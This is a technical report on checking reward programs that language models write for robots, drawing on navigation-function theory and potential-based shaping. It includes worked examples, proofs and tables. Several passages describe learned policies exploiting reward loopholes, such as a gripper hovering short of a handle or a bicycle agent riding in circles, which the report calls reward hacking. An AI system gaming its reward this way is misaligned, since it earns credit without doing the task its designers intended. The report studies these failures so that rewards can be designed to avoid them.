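# Checking machine-written shaping rewards for spurious optima: what navigation functions and potential-based shaping can guarantee

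## Potential fields, shaping rewards and what counts as a spurious optimum

In reinforcement learning, a machine acts, a reward function scores each step, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total score. Engineers used to write reward functions by hand, but since about 2023 language models have written many of them, as short programs, for robot arms, walking robots and simulated test worlds. Such a program can run without errors and still lead the robot to the wrong place. Robot navigation had a similar problem in the 1980s, when robots that steered by artificial force fields stopped in front of obstacles before reaching their goals. The question is whether machine-written rewards recreate those traps, and how far two older theories, navigation functions and potential-based shaping, can help prove that a given reward is free of them.

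Suppose a robot arm is meant to open a drawer, and its reward grows as the gripper nears the handle because the gripper must reach the handle to pull it. The gripper stops a centimetre short of the handle and stays there until time runs out, collecting the reward for nearness at every step without opening the drawer.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a drone rewarded for covering users hovers near them while its battery drains. It classes this as "reward hacking", which means exploiting a loophole in the reward instead of doing the intended task. *SOLE-R1* (2026), in which a vision-language model scores a robot's progress from video, lists cases where the robot gets undeserved credit for, among other things, appearing close or aligned without completing the task. Some hand-written rewards guard against this. *HANDFUL* (2026), a project on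 dexterous robot hands, uses a drawer-pulling reward whose term for reaching the handle jumps to its maximum as soon as the drawer starts to move, so that staying close no longer competes with the rest of the task.

### States, policies and returns

A *state* describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment, including the joint angles, the position of the gripper and how far the drawer has slid. An *action* is the next command to the motors. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for each possible action. An *episode* is one attempt, from a starting state to an end condition such as success or a time limit.

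At each step t the reward function turns the state and the action into a number, r_t. The learner's aim, which Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, give in its standard form, is a policy with the highest expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

The E stands for an average over everything random in the policy and the world. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. A reward of c on every step, forever, has a return of c/(1 − γ), so 1 point per step is worth 20 when γ = 0.95 and 100 when γ = 0.99. A small reward on every step can therefore outweigh a large one that comes once, which explains much of the trouble with hovering.

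The *task reward* defines success, and it is often *sparse*, meaning zero almost everywhere. For a grasping and lifting task, *Learning Reward for Physical Skills using Large Language Model* (2023) gives a short sparse reward function that returns 1 if the gripper touches the object and the object has left the floor, and 0 otherwise. This reward is clear but hard to learn from, because a robot that starts with random movements may never lift anything, and then every attempt scores 0.

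A *dense* reward gives feedback along the way. *REvolve* (2024) describes both a sparse and a dense reward for a simulated hand that must open a door. The sparse version gives 10 for reaching the goal and −0.1 otherwise. The dense version has terms for the distance between palm and handle and for the hinge angle, a small penalty on joint speed, and bonuses of 2, 8 and 10 as the door passes 0.2, 1.0 and 1.35 radians. The door counts as open at 1.35 radians, and the episode ends there.

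The *shaping term* is the extra reward a designer adds to the task reward to guide learning. Some systems train on a dense reward alone instead of the task reward. The shaping term is then the dense reward minus the task reward.

### Khatib's potential field

Navigation engineers used a form of dense guidance well before this. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, proposed that a robot could avoid collisions without first planning a path. Path planning ran far more slowly than the robot's motor control, and Khatib wanted the fast control loop to handle avoidance. In his scheme, the robot moves as if through a field of forces, attracted by the goal and repelled by obstacles.

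The forces come from an artificial potential U, a number for each position of the robot. The goal contributes ½k·|x − x_goal|², which is zero at the goal and grows with distance. If ρ is the robot's shortest distance to an obstacle, that obstacle contributes ½η·(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)² when ρ is at most ρ₀ and nothing beyond that, so its term rises to infinity at the surface. The constants k and η set the strengths of attraction and repulsion, and U is the sum of the goal's term and the terms for all obstacles. The motors push the robot in the direction in which U falls fastest, and a braking force proportional to speed makes it settle. Khatib demonstrated the method in real time on a PUMA 560, an industrial arm, with a vision system that tracked moving obstacles.

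In the same paper, Khatib notes that in cluttered surroundings the summed potential can have local minima, where the robot comes to a stable rest before reaching its goal. He attributes this to the method's "local perspective of the robot environment".

A wide, flat wall between a robot and its goal can trap the robot. Far from the wall, the attraction to the goal is stronger than the repulsion from the wall, so the robot advances. As it gets closer, the repulsion grows until it cancels the attraction, and the robot stops. If the robot is then nudged to the left, the repulsion still points straight back from the wall, but the attraction now points slightly to the right and returns the robot to where it stopped. If the obstacle is a round post instead, the same nudge tilts the repulsion to the left, and the robot slides around the post.

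Later work looked for potentials without such local minima. In *Exact Robot Navigation in Geometrically Complicated but Topologically Simple Spaces*, Rimon and Koditschek describe a navigation function as an artificial potential energy with "no spurious local minima". This report also uses "spurious" to mean an optimum that the designer did not intend. *Exact robot navigation using cost functions* presents potentials as a way of "translating automatically a robot task description into a feedback control law". Language models that write rewards do a comparable translation with an extra stage, because they turn the task description into a reward and training then turns the reward into a control law.

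Khatib's robot follows the local slope of the potential field, so it stays in any local minimum it reaches. A reinforcement learner maximises a sum of rewards over time and can in principle accept a worse position now for a better one later. It may therefore escape a local minimum that would trap Khatib's robot, but it can also fail in ways that a slope-follower cannot.

### How a language model writes a reward

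A *reward program* is executable code that computes a reward from the state and the action. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical procedure. A user supplies a one-sentence task, such as "push the chair to the marked position". Experts describe the simulator in Python classes, which list attributes such as the gripper's position and a cabinet handle's joint angle and target angle. From these, a language model (GPT-4 in the paper) writes a reward function. An interpreter runs the function and returns any error message to the model, which repairs the code. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy in simulation, using the function to compute the reward at every step. Afterwards, a person can watch videos of the result and describe what went wrong, and the model revises the code. Eureka, another system from the same period, searches over many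 candidate programs.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a similar arrangement in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. Their language model writes a function that takes the environment's reward, the details of the step and a small memory that lasts for the episode, and returns a shaped reward. The memory allows one-time bonuses, for example for picking up a key. A restricted sandbox first runs each function on dummy inputs.

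Before training starts, both procedures check that the code runs, but not which behaviour the reward favours. The manipulation programs are also almost certain to include nearness terms, because the prompt that Xie and colleagues publish for such tasks lists the typical parts of a reward, starting with the distance between gripper and object.

One of their printed examples comes close to the hovering gripper. For opening a cabinet door, GPT-4 wrote a program that adds four numbers at each step:

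- minus 0.4 times the distance from gripper to handle;
- 0.4 times the door's angle minus its target angle, which is negative until the door is open;
- minus 0.2 times the size of the action;
- 1.0 if the handle is not moving.

The last line of the generated program rewards stillness whether or not the door is open. The expert-written reward for the same task does so only after the door has passed its target angle. Under the generated program, a gripper resting at the handle of a closed door therefore collects the bonus from the start.

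### Three meanings of "spurious optimum"

The term "local optimum" often means different things in papers on navigation and papers on reinforcement learning. Three meanings need separate names, because a proof that rules out one kind of local optimum may not rule out the others.

A *trap in the potential* is a non-goal state from which every available small move makes the potential worse. For example, suppose the potential measures nearness to a cabinet handle, and the gripper is pressed against the wrong side of an open door, at the point on the panel closest to the handle. The gripper is in a trap because any step toward the edge of the door takes it farther from the handle. Whether a state is a trap depends on the potential, the shape of the surroundings and the moves the robot can make, not on the discount factor or the learning algorithm.

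A *changed optimum* occurs when the optimal policy under the shaped reward is not optimal under the task reward. In the dense door-opening reward from *REvolve*, a hand that holds the door at 1.2 radians collects a bonus of at least 8 at every step, while completing the task earns a single bonus of at most 20 and ends the episode. Whether the optimum changes depends on the rewards, the discount factor, the time limit and the rule that ends an episode, since all of these affect a policy's return. Wang and colleagues use the term "reward flooding" for the wider pattern in which continuous per-step rewards overwhelm the signal for completing the task, and note that such rewards can favour delaying the end of the episode.

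In the cabinet-door program, whether opening the door is better than hovering at the handle can depend on the discount factor. Let the target angle be 1 radian, and let the episode continue after the door is open. A gripper that hovers at the handle without moving earns 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 per step. With γ = 0.95, a value that Xie and colleagues used on this simulator, its discounted total is 12. A gripper that pulls the door open at an even pace over ten steps gets no stillness bonus while the door moves and then earns 1.0 per step. Its total is about 10.4, before the penalty for large actions, so hovering is the better policy. With γ = 0.99, the totals are 60 for hovering and about 89 for opening the door, so opening is better.

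Those sums assume that the bonus stops whenever the door moves. The expert-written reward treats slow movement as stillness. If the check in the generated program has a similar tolerance, pulling the door gently keeps the bonus throughout, and opening it gives the higher return at both discount factors. The tolerance is a constant in the simulator and does not appear in the reward program, so a reader cannot tell from the program alone whether its optimum is the intended one.

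A *training stall* occurs when a learner settles on a poor policy even though the best policy under its reward is the intended one. The machine-written lifting reward in *Learning Reward for Physical Skills using Large Language Model* gives 5 points per step for touching the object and 2 points per metre of height. A lift of 20 centimetres adds only 0.4 points per step, and each slip of the grip forfeits 5, so a learner may settle for touching. In an episode of fixed length, lifting and holding the object is still the best policy under this reward, but the learner has little incentive to find it. A stall is a failure of learning, so a different algorithm, a different random start or a longer run may remove it without a change to the reward.

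All three can produce the same video of a hovering gripper, and training curves do not separate them well either. One of the automated checks that Wang and colleagues describe warns that an agent "may be stuck in a local optimum" when its success rate stops improving, but a changed optimum can flatten the success rate just as a stall can. A better test is to compute the return, under the reward program, of a policy that does the task, perhaps one written by hand. If its return is higher than the hovering policy's, hovering is not the optimum and the learner has stalled. If even the best policy that does the task has a lower return than hovering, the reward is at fault and more training will not fix it.

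A navigation function φ is a smooth potential on the free space (the positions the robot can occupy without a collision). Its only minimum is the goal, so there is no other minimum to trap the robot. It takes its highest value on every obstacle boundary. Its critical points, where the slope vanishes, are non-degenerate, which means that each is an ordinary minimum, maximum or saddle rather than a flat shelf.

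Potential-based shaping adds a reward of the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ is a potential on states. Shaping terms of this form leave the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property called *policy invariance*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to terms without this form in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. According to the paper's abstract, the potential can be arbitrary, so it may contain many traps.

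Neither theorem covers training stalls. One describes a function on a space and the other a set of optimal policies, and neither includes a learning algorithm with a finite number of attempts. Lee and colleagues argue that policy invariance guarantees an unbiased objective, but not that the policy a learner actually reaches will be better than one trained on the task reward alone. That is a fair description of what the theorem leaves out, but the theorem is still a safeguard against changed optima.

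### Signs

The potential-field and reward-shaping literatures use opposite signs. Khatib's potential and the navigation function φ are low at the goal and high at obstacles, and the robot moves downhill. In this report, the shaping potential Φ is higher nearer the goal, and a move that raises it is progress. A navigation function can be used for shaping by setting Φ = −φ. A local minimum of φ is then a local maximum of Φ, so a "trap in the potential" is the same state in either notation.

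Sign errors in a reward function are harmful and easy to make. Lee and colleagues asked twelve graduate students to write rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Two of the twelve finished reward functions had the wrong sign on the distance term, so the arm earned more by moving away from the cabinet.

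## What the navigation-function theorems guarantee

Potential fields spread quickly among robot builders, who could program them in little time and at first got acceptable results. Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, described what went wrong on a real machine. Their robot, CARMEL, weighed about 125 kg and drove at up to 0.8 metres per second. Each occupied cell of its map pushed it away with a force that fell with the square of the distance, and the target pulled it with a constant force. For the experiments they switched off the ultrasonic sensors and entered the obstacles into the map by hand, so noisy readings cannot explain the results. They found four kinds of failure:

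- In a dead end, such as the inside of a U-shaped obstacle, the robot gets stuck or repeats the same movements.
- Two obstacles close together, such as the sides of a door frame, jointly push the robot away from the gap, and it may turn away instead of going through.
- Beside a wall, a small break in the wall can start the robot swinging from side to side.
- In a narrow corridor, which repels the robot from both sides, the swings can grow until it crashes. CARMEL crashed after a wall jutted into its passage, although it adjusted smoothly in a wider corridor.

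The oscillations depend on the robot as well as on the potential. In Koren and Borenstein's analysis, they become more likely as the robot drives faster, steers more sluggishly or updates its commands less often. They can occur even in a potential without traps, so a theorem about minima does not rule them out. The dead end, by contrast, is a trap in the potential. Koren and Borenstein dealt with it by calling a global path planner whenever the robot got stuck, and they later gave up potential fields.

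Ge and Cui (2000), in *New potential functions for mobile robot path planning*, address another failure, in which the goal is so close to an obstacle that the repulsion keeps the robot from reaching it. They make the repulsive term also depend on the distance between the robot and the goal, so that the goal is the global minimum of the total potential and the robot can come to rest there. This change does not remove local minima elsewhere, so the robot can still get stuck before it reaches the goal.

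### A trap in numbers

Khatib's formulas give the forces in the flat-wall trap, here with the goal 4 metres behind the face of the wall. If the attraction strength is 1, the attraction equals the distance to the goal. With a repulsion strength η of 10 and a repulsion range ρ₀ of 2 metres, the repulsion at distance ρ from the wall is 10·(1/ρ − 1/2)/ρ².

| Distance to wall | Attraction | Repulsion | Robot moves |
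|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 5.5 | 0.74 | forward |
| 1.0 m | 5.0 | 5.0 | not at all |
| 0.5 m | 4.5 | 60 | back |

The robot settles 1 metre from the wall. If something pushes it 10 centimetres sideways, the attraction pulls it back with a force of 0.1.

If a round post of radius 1 metre replaces the wall, with its near side in the same place, the forces on the straight line to the goal do not change. The robot therefore still has a balance point 1 metre from the post and 2 metres from its centre. But after the same push, the repulsion has a sideways part of 5 × 0.1/2 = 0.25, which exceeds the opposing 0.1. The balance point is now a *saddle*, where the potential rises in one direction and falls in another.

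The same constants reproduce Ge and Cui's problem. If the goal lies half a metre from the flat wall, on the robot's side, the robot stops about 94 centimetres short of the goal.

### The four conditions

Koditschek and Rimon (1990), in *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, constructed potentials whose only critical points besides the goal are saddles of this harmless kind. The definition of a navigation function φ has four conditions, each with a practical reason. The free space must be connected and bounded, and φ assigns each point in that space a number from 0 to 1.

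The function must be smooth because the controller uses its slope directly as the motor command. *Exact robot navigation using cost functions* requires it to be analytic, which rules out formulas patched together from pieces. The paper calls this preference for closed formulas over logical decisions "ideological" and says it will often be impossible to follow in real scenes. Later versions of the definition require only two continuous derivatives.

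The free space has to be connected because the goal must be the function's only minimum. If the free space included a sealed room, the function would have a minimum in that room even if the goal were outside it.

The critical points must be non-degenerate, meaning that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is invertible at each of them. *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek* (LaValle, 2020) gives a plateau, where a robot has no slope to follow, as an example of what this condition prevents. Non-degeneracy also keeps the set of starting points that lead to a saddle negligibly small.

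Finally, φ must equal 1 on every boundary and be less than 1 everywhere else. A robot that only moves downhill on φ can never reach a higher value than it started with, so it cannot touch a wall. A robot with mass can coast uphill, so its controller adds braking to the downhill force from φ. If no other forces act, the sum of φ and the robot's kinetic energy never increases. A robot that starts from rest has a sum below 1, so it cannot reach a wall either. The slope of φ also stays bounded, whereas Khatib's repulsion grows without limit near an obstacle and can exceed the force any motor can supply.

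Paternain, Koditschek and Ribeiro (2016) state the result of these conditions as a theorem in *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles*. A robot that follows the downhill slope of a navigation function always stays in the free space, and it converges to the goal from almost every starting point.

### The Rimon–Koditschek formula

The standard construction is

φ = f / (f^k + β)^(1/k)

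Here f measures the distance to the goal, and in the simplest case it is the squared distance. The function β is a product with one factor for each obstacle and one for the outer wall of the workspace. A round obstacle with centre xᵢ and radius rᵢ has the factor βᵢ = |x − xᵢ|² − rᵢ², which is zero on the surface and positive outside. The factor for the outer wall is similar but positive inside. β is therefore zero exactly where the robot touches an obstacle or the wall. This makes φ = 0 at the goal, where f = 0, and φ = f/f = 1 on any boundary, where β = 0.

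The number k sets the balance between goal and obstacles. The slope of φ vanishes away from the goal only where

kβ∇f = f∇β

with ∇ standing for the slope of each function. In open space β is well above zero, so for large k the left side outweighs the right and the two cannot be equal. Critical points can then survive only in thin layers next to the obstacles, where β is nearly zero.

If we ignore the outer wall and place a single round obstacle of radius 2 metres with its centre 4 metres from the goal, the only critical point besides the goal lies directly behind the obstacle, as seen from the goal. If ρ is its distance from the obstacle's centre and s = ρ + 4 is its distance from the goal, the equation becomes k(ρ² − 4) = ρs. The critical point is 3.46 metres from the obstacle's surface for k = 2, 0.34 metres for k = 10 and 0.03 metres for k = 100.

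This critical point is also a saddle. The sideways second derivative of φ there has the sign of ρ − s, which is negative because the obstacle's centre is nearer than the goal, so the potential decreases to both sides. With one round obstacle, this holds for every k that produces such a point. With several obstacles, the factors for the others also bend the potential and can create minima. Raising k enough moves each critical point so close to one obstacle that the obstacle's shape determines whether the point is a saddle or a minimum, and if the obstacle is round, the point is always a saddle.

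*Exact robot navigation using cost functions* proves this for any number of separate balls inside a larger ball, in any number of dimensions. For each such arrangement, there is a threshold N such that φ is a navigation function for every integer k ≥ N.

The threshold rises as obstacles move closer together. Paternain and colleagues ran 100 simulations per setting, using random worlds of radius 20 with elliptical obstacles in two and three dimensions. They placed the obstacle centres near the corners of a square or cube, with each corner a distance d from the middle along each axis.

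| Offset d | k at which some runs missed the goal | k at which every run reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none reported | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 |

There were no collisions in any run, even when k was too small. The boundary condition prevents them at any k, but whether there are traps depends on k.

A large k causes two practical problems. In simulations of more complicated worlds, Rimon and Koditschek found that the valleys of the potential ran so close to the obstacles that the slope changed too abruptly for practical use, and higher parameter values made this worse. A large k also flattens φ. In the example above with k = 10, when the robot is 7 metres from the goal and directly behind the obstacle, φ differs from 1 by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸, so double-precision arithmetic rounds φ to exactly 1. A controller that needs only the direction of the slope can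 calculate and rescale the slope separately, but a shaping term uses differences between values of φ, which would all be zero here. Measuring distances in units of 10 metres increases these differences without moving the critical points, and φ at the same spot is then about 0.66.

Choosing k is the weakest part of the method in practice. The original proof gives a bound for a sufficient k, but computing it requires the exact position and size of every obstacle. Berkane (2020), in *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones*, calls the unknown tuning the major drawback of navigation functions, and *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) criticizes them as "not correct by construction". That criticism is fair if someone uses the formula with an arbitrary k.

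Some systems adjust k while running. Paternain and colleagues propose a procedure that raises k by one whenever the robot stops away from the minimum, moves the robot to a random point nearby and tries again, up to a fixed maximum. *Source Seeking in Unknown Environments with Convex Obstacles* (Angélico, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) sets k to 6 in one simulation with five round obstacles. In another, it starts k at 0 and adds one for each obstacle the robot discovers.

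### Why some starting points must fail

No choice of k removes the saddles. Suppose a post stands between a robot and its goal. The robot passes the post on the left from some starting points and on the right from others. If its direction of motion varies continuously with its position, there must be points in between from which it does neither. *Stability and stabilization* illustrates this with a dog going around an obstacle to reach a motionless cat. It relies on Milnor's theorem that the region a smooth rule steers to a stable resting point must have the same topology as unobstructed space, so that region cannot be all of a space with a hole in it.

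Each obstacle therefore adds at least one critical point, which a smooth potential can at best make a saddle. Rimon and Koditschek's simulated floor plan has one saddle near each of its three internal obstacles. With a single post in a plane, the starting points that lead to the saddle form a line behind the post, on the side away from the goal. Because a line has no area, the guarantee still holds for "almost every start". Robots that start close to the line reach the goal, but they linger near the saddle first.

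Convergence from every start requires giving up either smoothness or determinism. The controller in *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* gives up smoothness by switching between modes, and it reaches the target from every start among ellipsoidal obstacles. Elamvazhuthi (2026), in *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds*, adds random noise to the controls and proves convergence for connected spaces with obstacles. If an obstacle is non-convex, such as one with a hollow, the noisy system may still stay in the wrong place for a long time. Reinforcement learners also try random actions, so saddles should hinder them far less than hollows do.

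### Stretched potentials and flat obstacles

The results so far assume that f is round, meaning that it grows equally in all directions. Many useful potentials are not. A robot that climbs a wooded hill by sensing the slope has to accept the shape of the hill, and a reward program may weight errors in height more heavily than errors to the side. Paternain and colleagues extended the theorem to such potentials. They assume that f and the obstacle functions are strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with curvature above some positive minimum) and that the obstacles do not touch. Their condition must hold at every point x_s on the surface of every obstacle i:

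(λ_max/λ_min) · ∇βᵢ(x_s)·(x_s − x*) / |x_s − x*|² < μᵢ_min

The goal is x*. λ_max and λ_min bound the curvature of f, so their ratio measures how stretched f is, and μᵢ_min is the smallest curvature of the obstacle function. If the condition holds and k is large enough, φ is a navigation function. Its minimum is at the goal if f is zero there. Otherwise, a large enough k brings the minimum as close to the goal as desired.

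Their example uses the round obstacle described above, with radius 2 and centre (−4, 0), and the goal at the origin. Let f = x² + λy², which makes the stretch equal to λ. The worst point on the obstacle is the one farthest from the goal, at (−6, 0). There ∇β = (−4, 0) and x_s − x* = (−6, 0), so the fraction is 24/36 = 2/3. Since the curvature μ_min is 2, the condition is 2λ/3 < 2, or λ < 3.

- With λ = 2, the left side is 1.33 and the condition holds.
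- With λ = 3, the left side is exactly 2 and the condition fails. In a simulation with k = 10, the robot came to rest behind the obstacle.

With λ = 2.8 the condition holds, but k = 10 is still too small to prevent a trap. The sideways test from the previous example becomes λρ < s. At k = 10 the critical point has ρ = 2.34 and s = 6.34, so the largest stretch without a trap is 2.71. At k = 100 it is 2.97, so there is no trap at λ = 2.8. A program that checked only the condition would miss the trap at k = 10.

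Satisfying the inequality is sufficient but not necessary for a world to have no trap. When Paternain and colleagues moved the obstacle to (0, −4) and kept λ = 3, the inequality still failed, but the robot reached the goal because the stronger pull now ran along the line to the goal instead of across it. In random worlds built to violate the inequality at every obstacle, 99% of runs succeeded at each spacing. But each run tests only one starting point, so a successful run does not prove that its world has no trap.

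For ellipsoidal obstacles, the condition takes a simpler form:

(λ_max/λ_min) · (μᵢ_max/μᵢ_min) < 1 + dᵢ/rᵢ

Here dᵢ is the distance from the obstacle's centre to the goal, and rᵢ is half the obstacle's length. The second ratio is the obstacle's flatness, which is the square of its length-to-width ratio. With a round f and round obstacles, the left side is 1 and the condition always holds. An ellipse 2 metres long and 40 centimetres wide has a flatness of 25, so the condition holds only if the goal is more than 24 metres from the ellipse's centre.

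That figure is cautious, since 4.8 metres is enough if the goal lies straight behind the middle of the broad side and f is round. When a robot slides a short way along the back of an obstacle, it gets closer to the goal if the surface curves more tightly than a circle centred on the goal, and farther away if the surface is flatter. The broad side of this ellipse has a radius of curvature of 5 metres, so the robot cannot get trapped there if the goal is more than 5 metres from the far surface. A flat wall has an infinite radius of curvature, so no distance is enough.

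Kumar, Paternain and Ribeiro (2019), in *Navigation of a Quadratic Potential with Ellipsoidal Obstacles*, removed the limit on flatness by changing the motion. With one obstacle, the robot's motion combines a pull straight towards the goal with a push straight away from the obstacle's centre, with the original f and β as weights. The robot converges from almost every starting position, rather than from every position as the abstract states, because the pull and the push still cancel at a point directly behind the obstacle. The corrected motion is no longer the slope of φ, and in general it is not the slope of any potential, so it can steer a robot but does not supply a potential for potential-based shaping.

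### Other shapes

Koditschek and Rimon proved that smooth, reversible deformations preserve navigation functions. If such a map turns a complicated space into one with round obstacles, each point in the original space can take the value of φ at the point it maps to, and no new minima appear. Rimon and Koditschek built these maps for star-shaped obstacles, which contain a point with a straight line of sight to all the others, and then for obstacles made of overlapping stars joined like the branches of a tree. This class can include a U-shaped wall, which is three bars joined in a chain, so the theory covers the dead end that trapped CARMEL. The computation required grows polynomially with the geometric complexity of the scene but, in the worst case, exponentially with the number of directions in which the robot can move.

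Smooth navigation functions also exist on any smooth free space, as Koditschek and Rimon note from results by the mathematician Stephen Smale. This existence result gives no formula for constructing them.

### What a reward program would have to supply

All these guarantees depend on how the potential is constructed. An engineer starts with a known geometry, inserts it into a fixed formula and raises k until the proof applies. *Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions* describes the navigation function as encoding complete information about the free space and the goal. Some later work relaxes the need for complete information. Paternain and Ribeiro (2017), in *Stochastic Artificial Potentials for Online Safe Navigation*, prove convergence with noisy local measurements, provided that the errors average out and the same geometric conditions hold. None of the theorems provides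 a way to decide whether an arbitrary potential has traps, which is a different and harder problem. Potentials of other forms, including the cost of the best remaining path to the goal, can also be free of traps, but these proofs don't cover them.

The cabinet-door reward program that GPT-4 wrote for Xie and colleagues is typical, and it is far from meeting the theorem's requirements. Its action penalty and stillness bonus depend on how the robot moves, so they cannot be part of a potential defined on positions. The theorem covers a quotient, but the program combines its distance and angle terms in a weighted sum, as Khatib's scheme does. It also has no obstacle functions. Its target is a door angle that many arm positions satisfy, whereas a navigation function needs a single goal point.

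For the theorem to apply, a program would have to supply a smooth, convex f that is zero only at a single goal configuration, and a function βᵢ for each obstacle, written in the coordinates in which the robot moves. For an arm, these coordinates are joint angles, and a round post in the room is generally not round in them. The obstacles would also have to be separate and meet the curvature condition, or come with a map that deforms them into ones that do. Fixed code could then assemble φ and choose k, so the language model would never write the final formula.

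The theorems also assume that the robot can move in whatever direction the slope of φ points. Paternain and colleagues tried their method on a simulated two-wheeled robot, which cannot move sideways. It reached the goal in their examples, but they state that its controller has no stability guarantee. An object that moves only when a gripper pushes it fits this assumption even less.

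## What the potential-based shaping theorem guarantees

A reinforcement learner can go round in circles, unlike a robot that follows the slope of a potential, which would have to return to a height it had already left. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the way back.

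The shaping had changed the optimum, because circling earned more reward. University of Toronto lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reduce the problem to a row of four cells with the goal at the end. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. If a designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. The pair earns 1 point, so the agent can always gain more by repeating it before going to the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every step back, the pair loses 2 points, as it did before the shaping.

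The corrected design amounts to giving the cells the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 and paying the agent the difference whenever it moves.

### The theorem and its proof

Let Φ be a fixed potential, and let the shaping term for a step from state s to state s′ be

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that adding F to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. To prove it, take any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

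[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens at every later state except the last. After T steps the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. The shaping then changes the return of every path from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). This shift doesn't change which policy has the highest return or the gaps between policies' returns, so a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return under the task reward also falls 0.1 short under the shaped reward.

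The proof does not use the shape of Φ, so the potential can even point away from the goal.

Shaping rewards can look wrong on a single step even when their total is right. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to a handle in centimetres, and γ = 0.99. A gripper that stands still 50 centimetres away earns 0.99 × (−50) + 50 = 0.5 points per step, which looks like a reward for doing nothing. Over an endless episode, the discounted total is 50 points. A gripper that goes to the handle and stays there also collects a total of 50 points of shaping, so idling has no advantage. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes the same point about loops. A loop can earn some shaping reward, but the theorem rules out loops that are profitable relative to the task reward.

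A poor potential can still slow learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for a broad class of learners that keep a table of value estimates, shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as using that potential to set the initial estimates. A bad Φ therefore gives such a learner bad initial estimates, which experience can correct.

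### What the converse means

The theorem also has a converse, which Bahrpeyma explains as the claim that no other form of shaping is safe for all possible dynamics. Other forms can still be safe for a particular robot in a particular place, though people sometimes read the converse as ruling them out entirely.

Whether a bonus changes the optimal policy can depend on the environment. For example, a robot must choose between two one-way corridors that both lead to a goal worth 10 points, with γ = 0.99, and a designer adds a one-time bonus of 3 points for taking the right corridor. If the left corridor takes 10 steps and the right one takes 60, the left is worth 9.1 and the right is worth 8.5 with the bonus, so the left corridor remains optimal. If the right corridor takes only 12 steps, it is worth 11.9 with the bonus, so the robot takes it even though the left one is faster.

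The original converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so even a jump from one end of the room to the other is possible. Designers usually know more, and *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves a stronger version for those who know which moves are impossible. It requires that wherever a state has two possible successors, the robot may have a separate action leading to each. Under that condition, the potential-based form is still the only one safe for every task reward and all dynamics that fit what the designer knows. For example, knowing that a robot moves one cell at a time on a grid, but not where the walls are, does not make any other form safe.

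Other constructions are also safe, given extra structure. Bahrpeyma reviews several by Forbes and colleagues, including one that adds an exploration bonus and subtracts it in full before the episode ends. A reward program without the potential-based form may therefore be harmless, but the theorem does not guarantee this, and someone would have to analyse the program together with the robot and the task to find out.

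### Where the sum stops cancelling

As Bahrpeyma states it, the 1999 theorem covers a discounted task that never ends, with a potential that stays fixed throughout training. Robot training departs from these conditions in several ways, each of which affects a specific part of the telescoping sum.

If Φ is unbounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) may not shrink to zero. For example, a natural potential for nearness is 1/distance, which is 2 for a gripper half a metre from a handle. Suppose the gripper closes 1% of the remaining distance at each step, and γ = 0.99. Its potential grows exactly as fast as γᵗ shrinks, so the shaping reward is 0 at every step and the total is 0. On any path where Φ stays bounded, the shaping total is −2. Approaching the handle forever therefore gives a total 2 higher than any such path, and if the task reward is 1, the gripper's best policy is never to arrive. Using 1/(distance + 0.01)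 instead caps the potential at 100 and removes the problem.

Episodes that end cause more trouble in practice. After N steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and the final state s_N depends on what the robot did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the rewards for entering them become 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the end state with no task reward is better for any γ above about 0.1.

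Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to 0 in whatever state the episode ends. Dropping the shaping reward on the last step is not enough, because the states just before the end can have unequal potentials too. With this remedy, a gripper that has reached a potential of 20 loses 20 points on the step that finishes the task. A programmer may mistake this penalty for a bug, but removing it also removes the guarantee.

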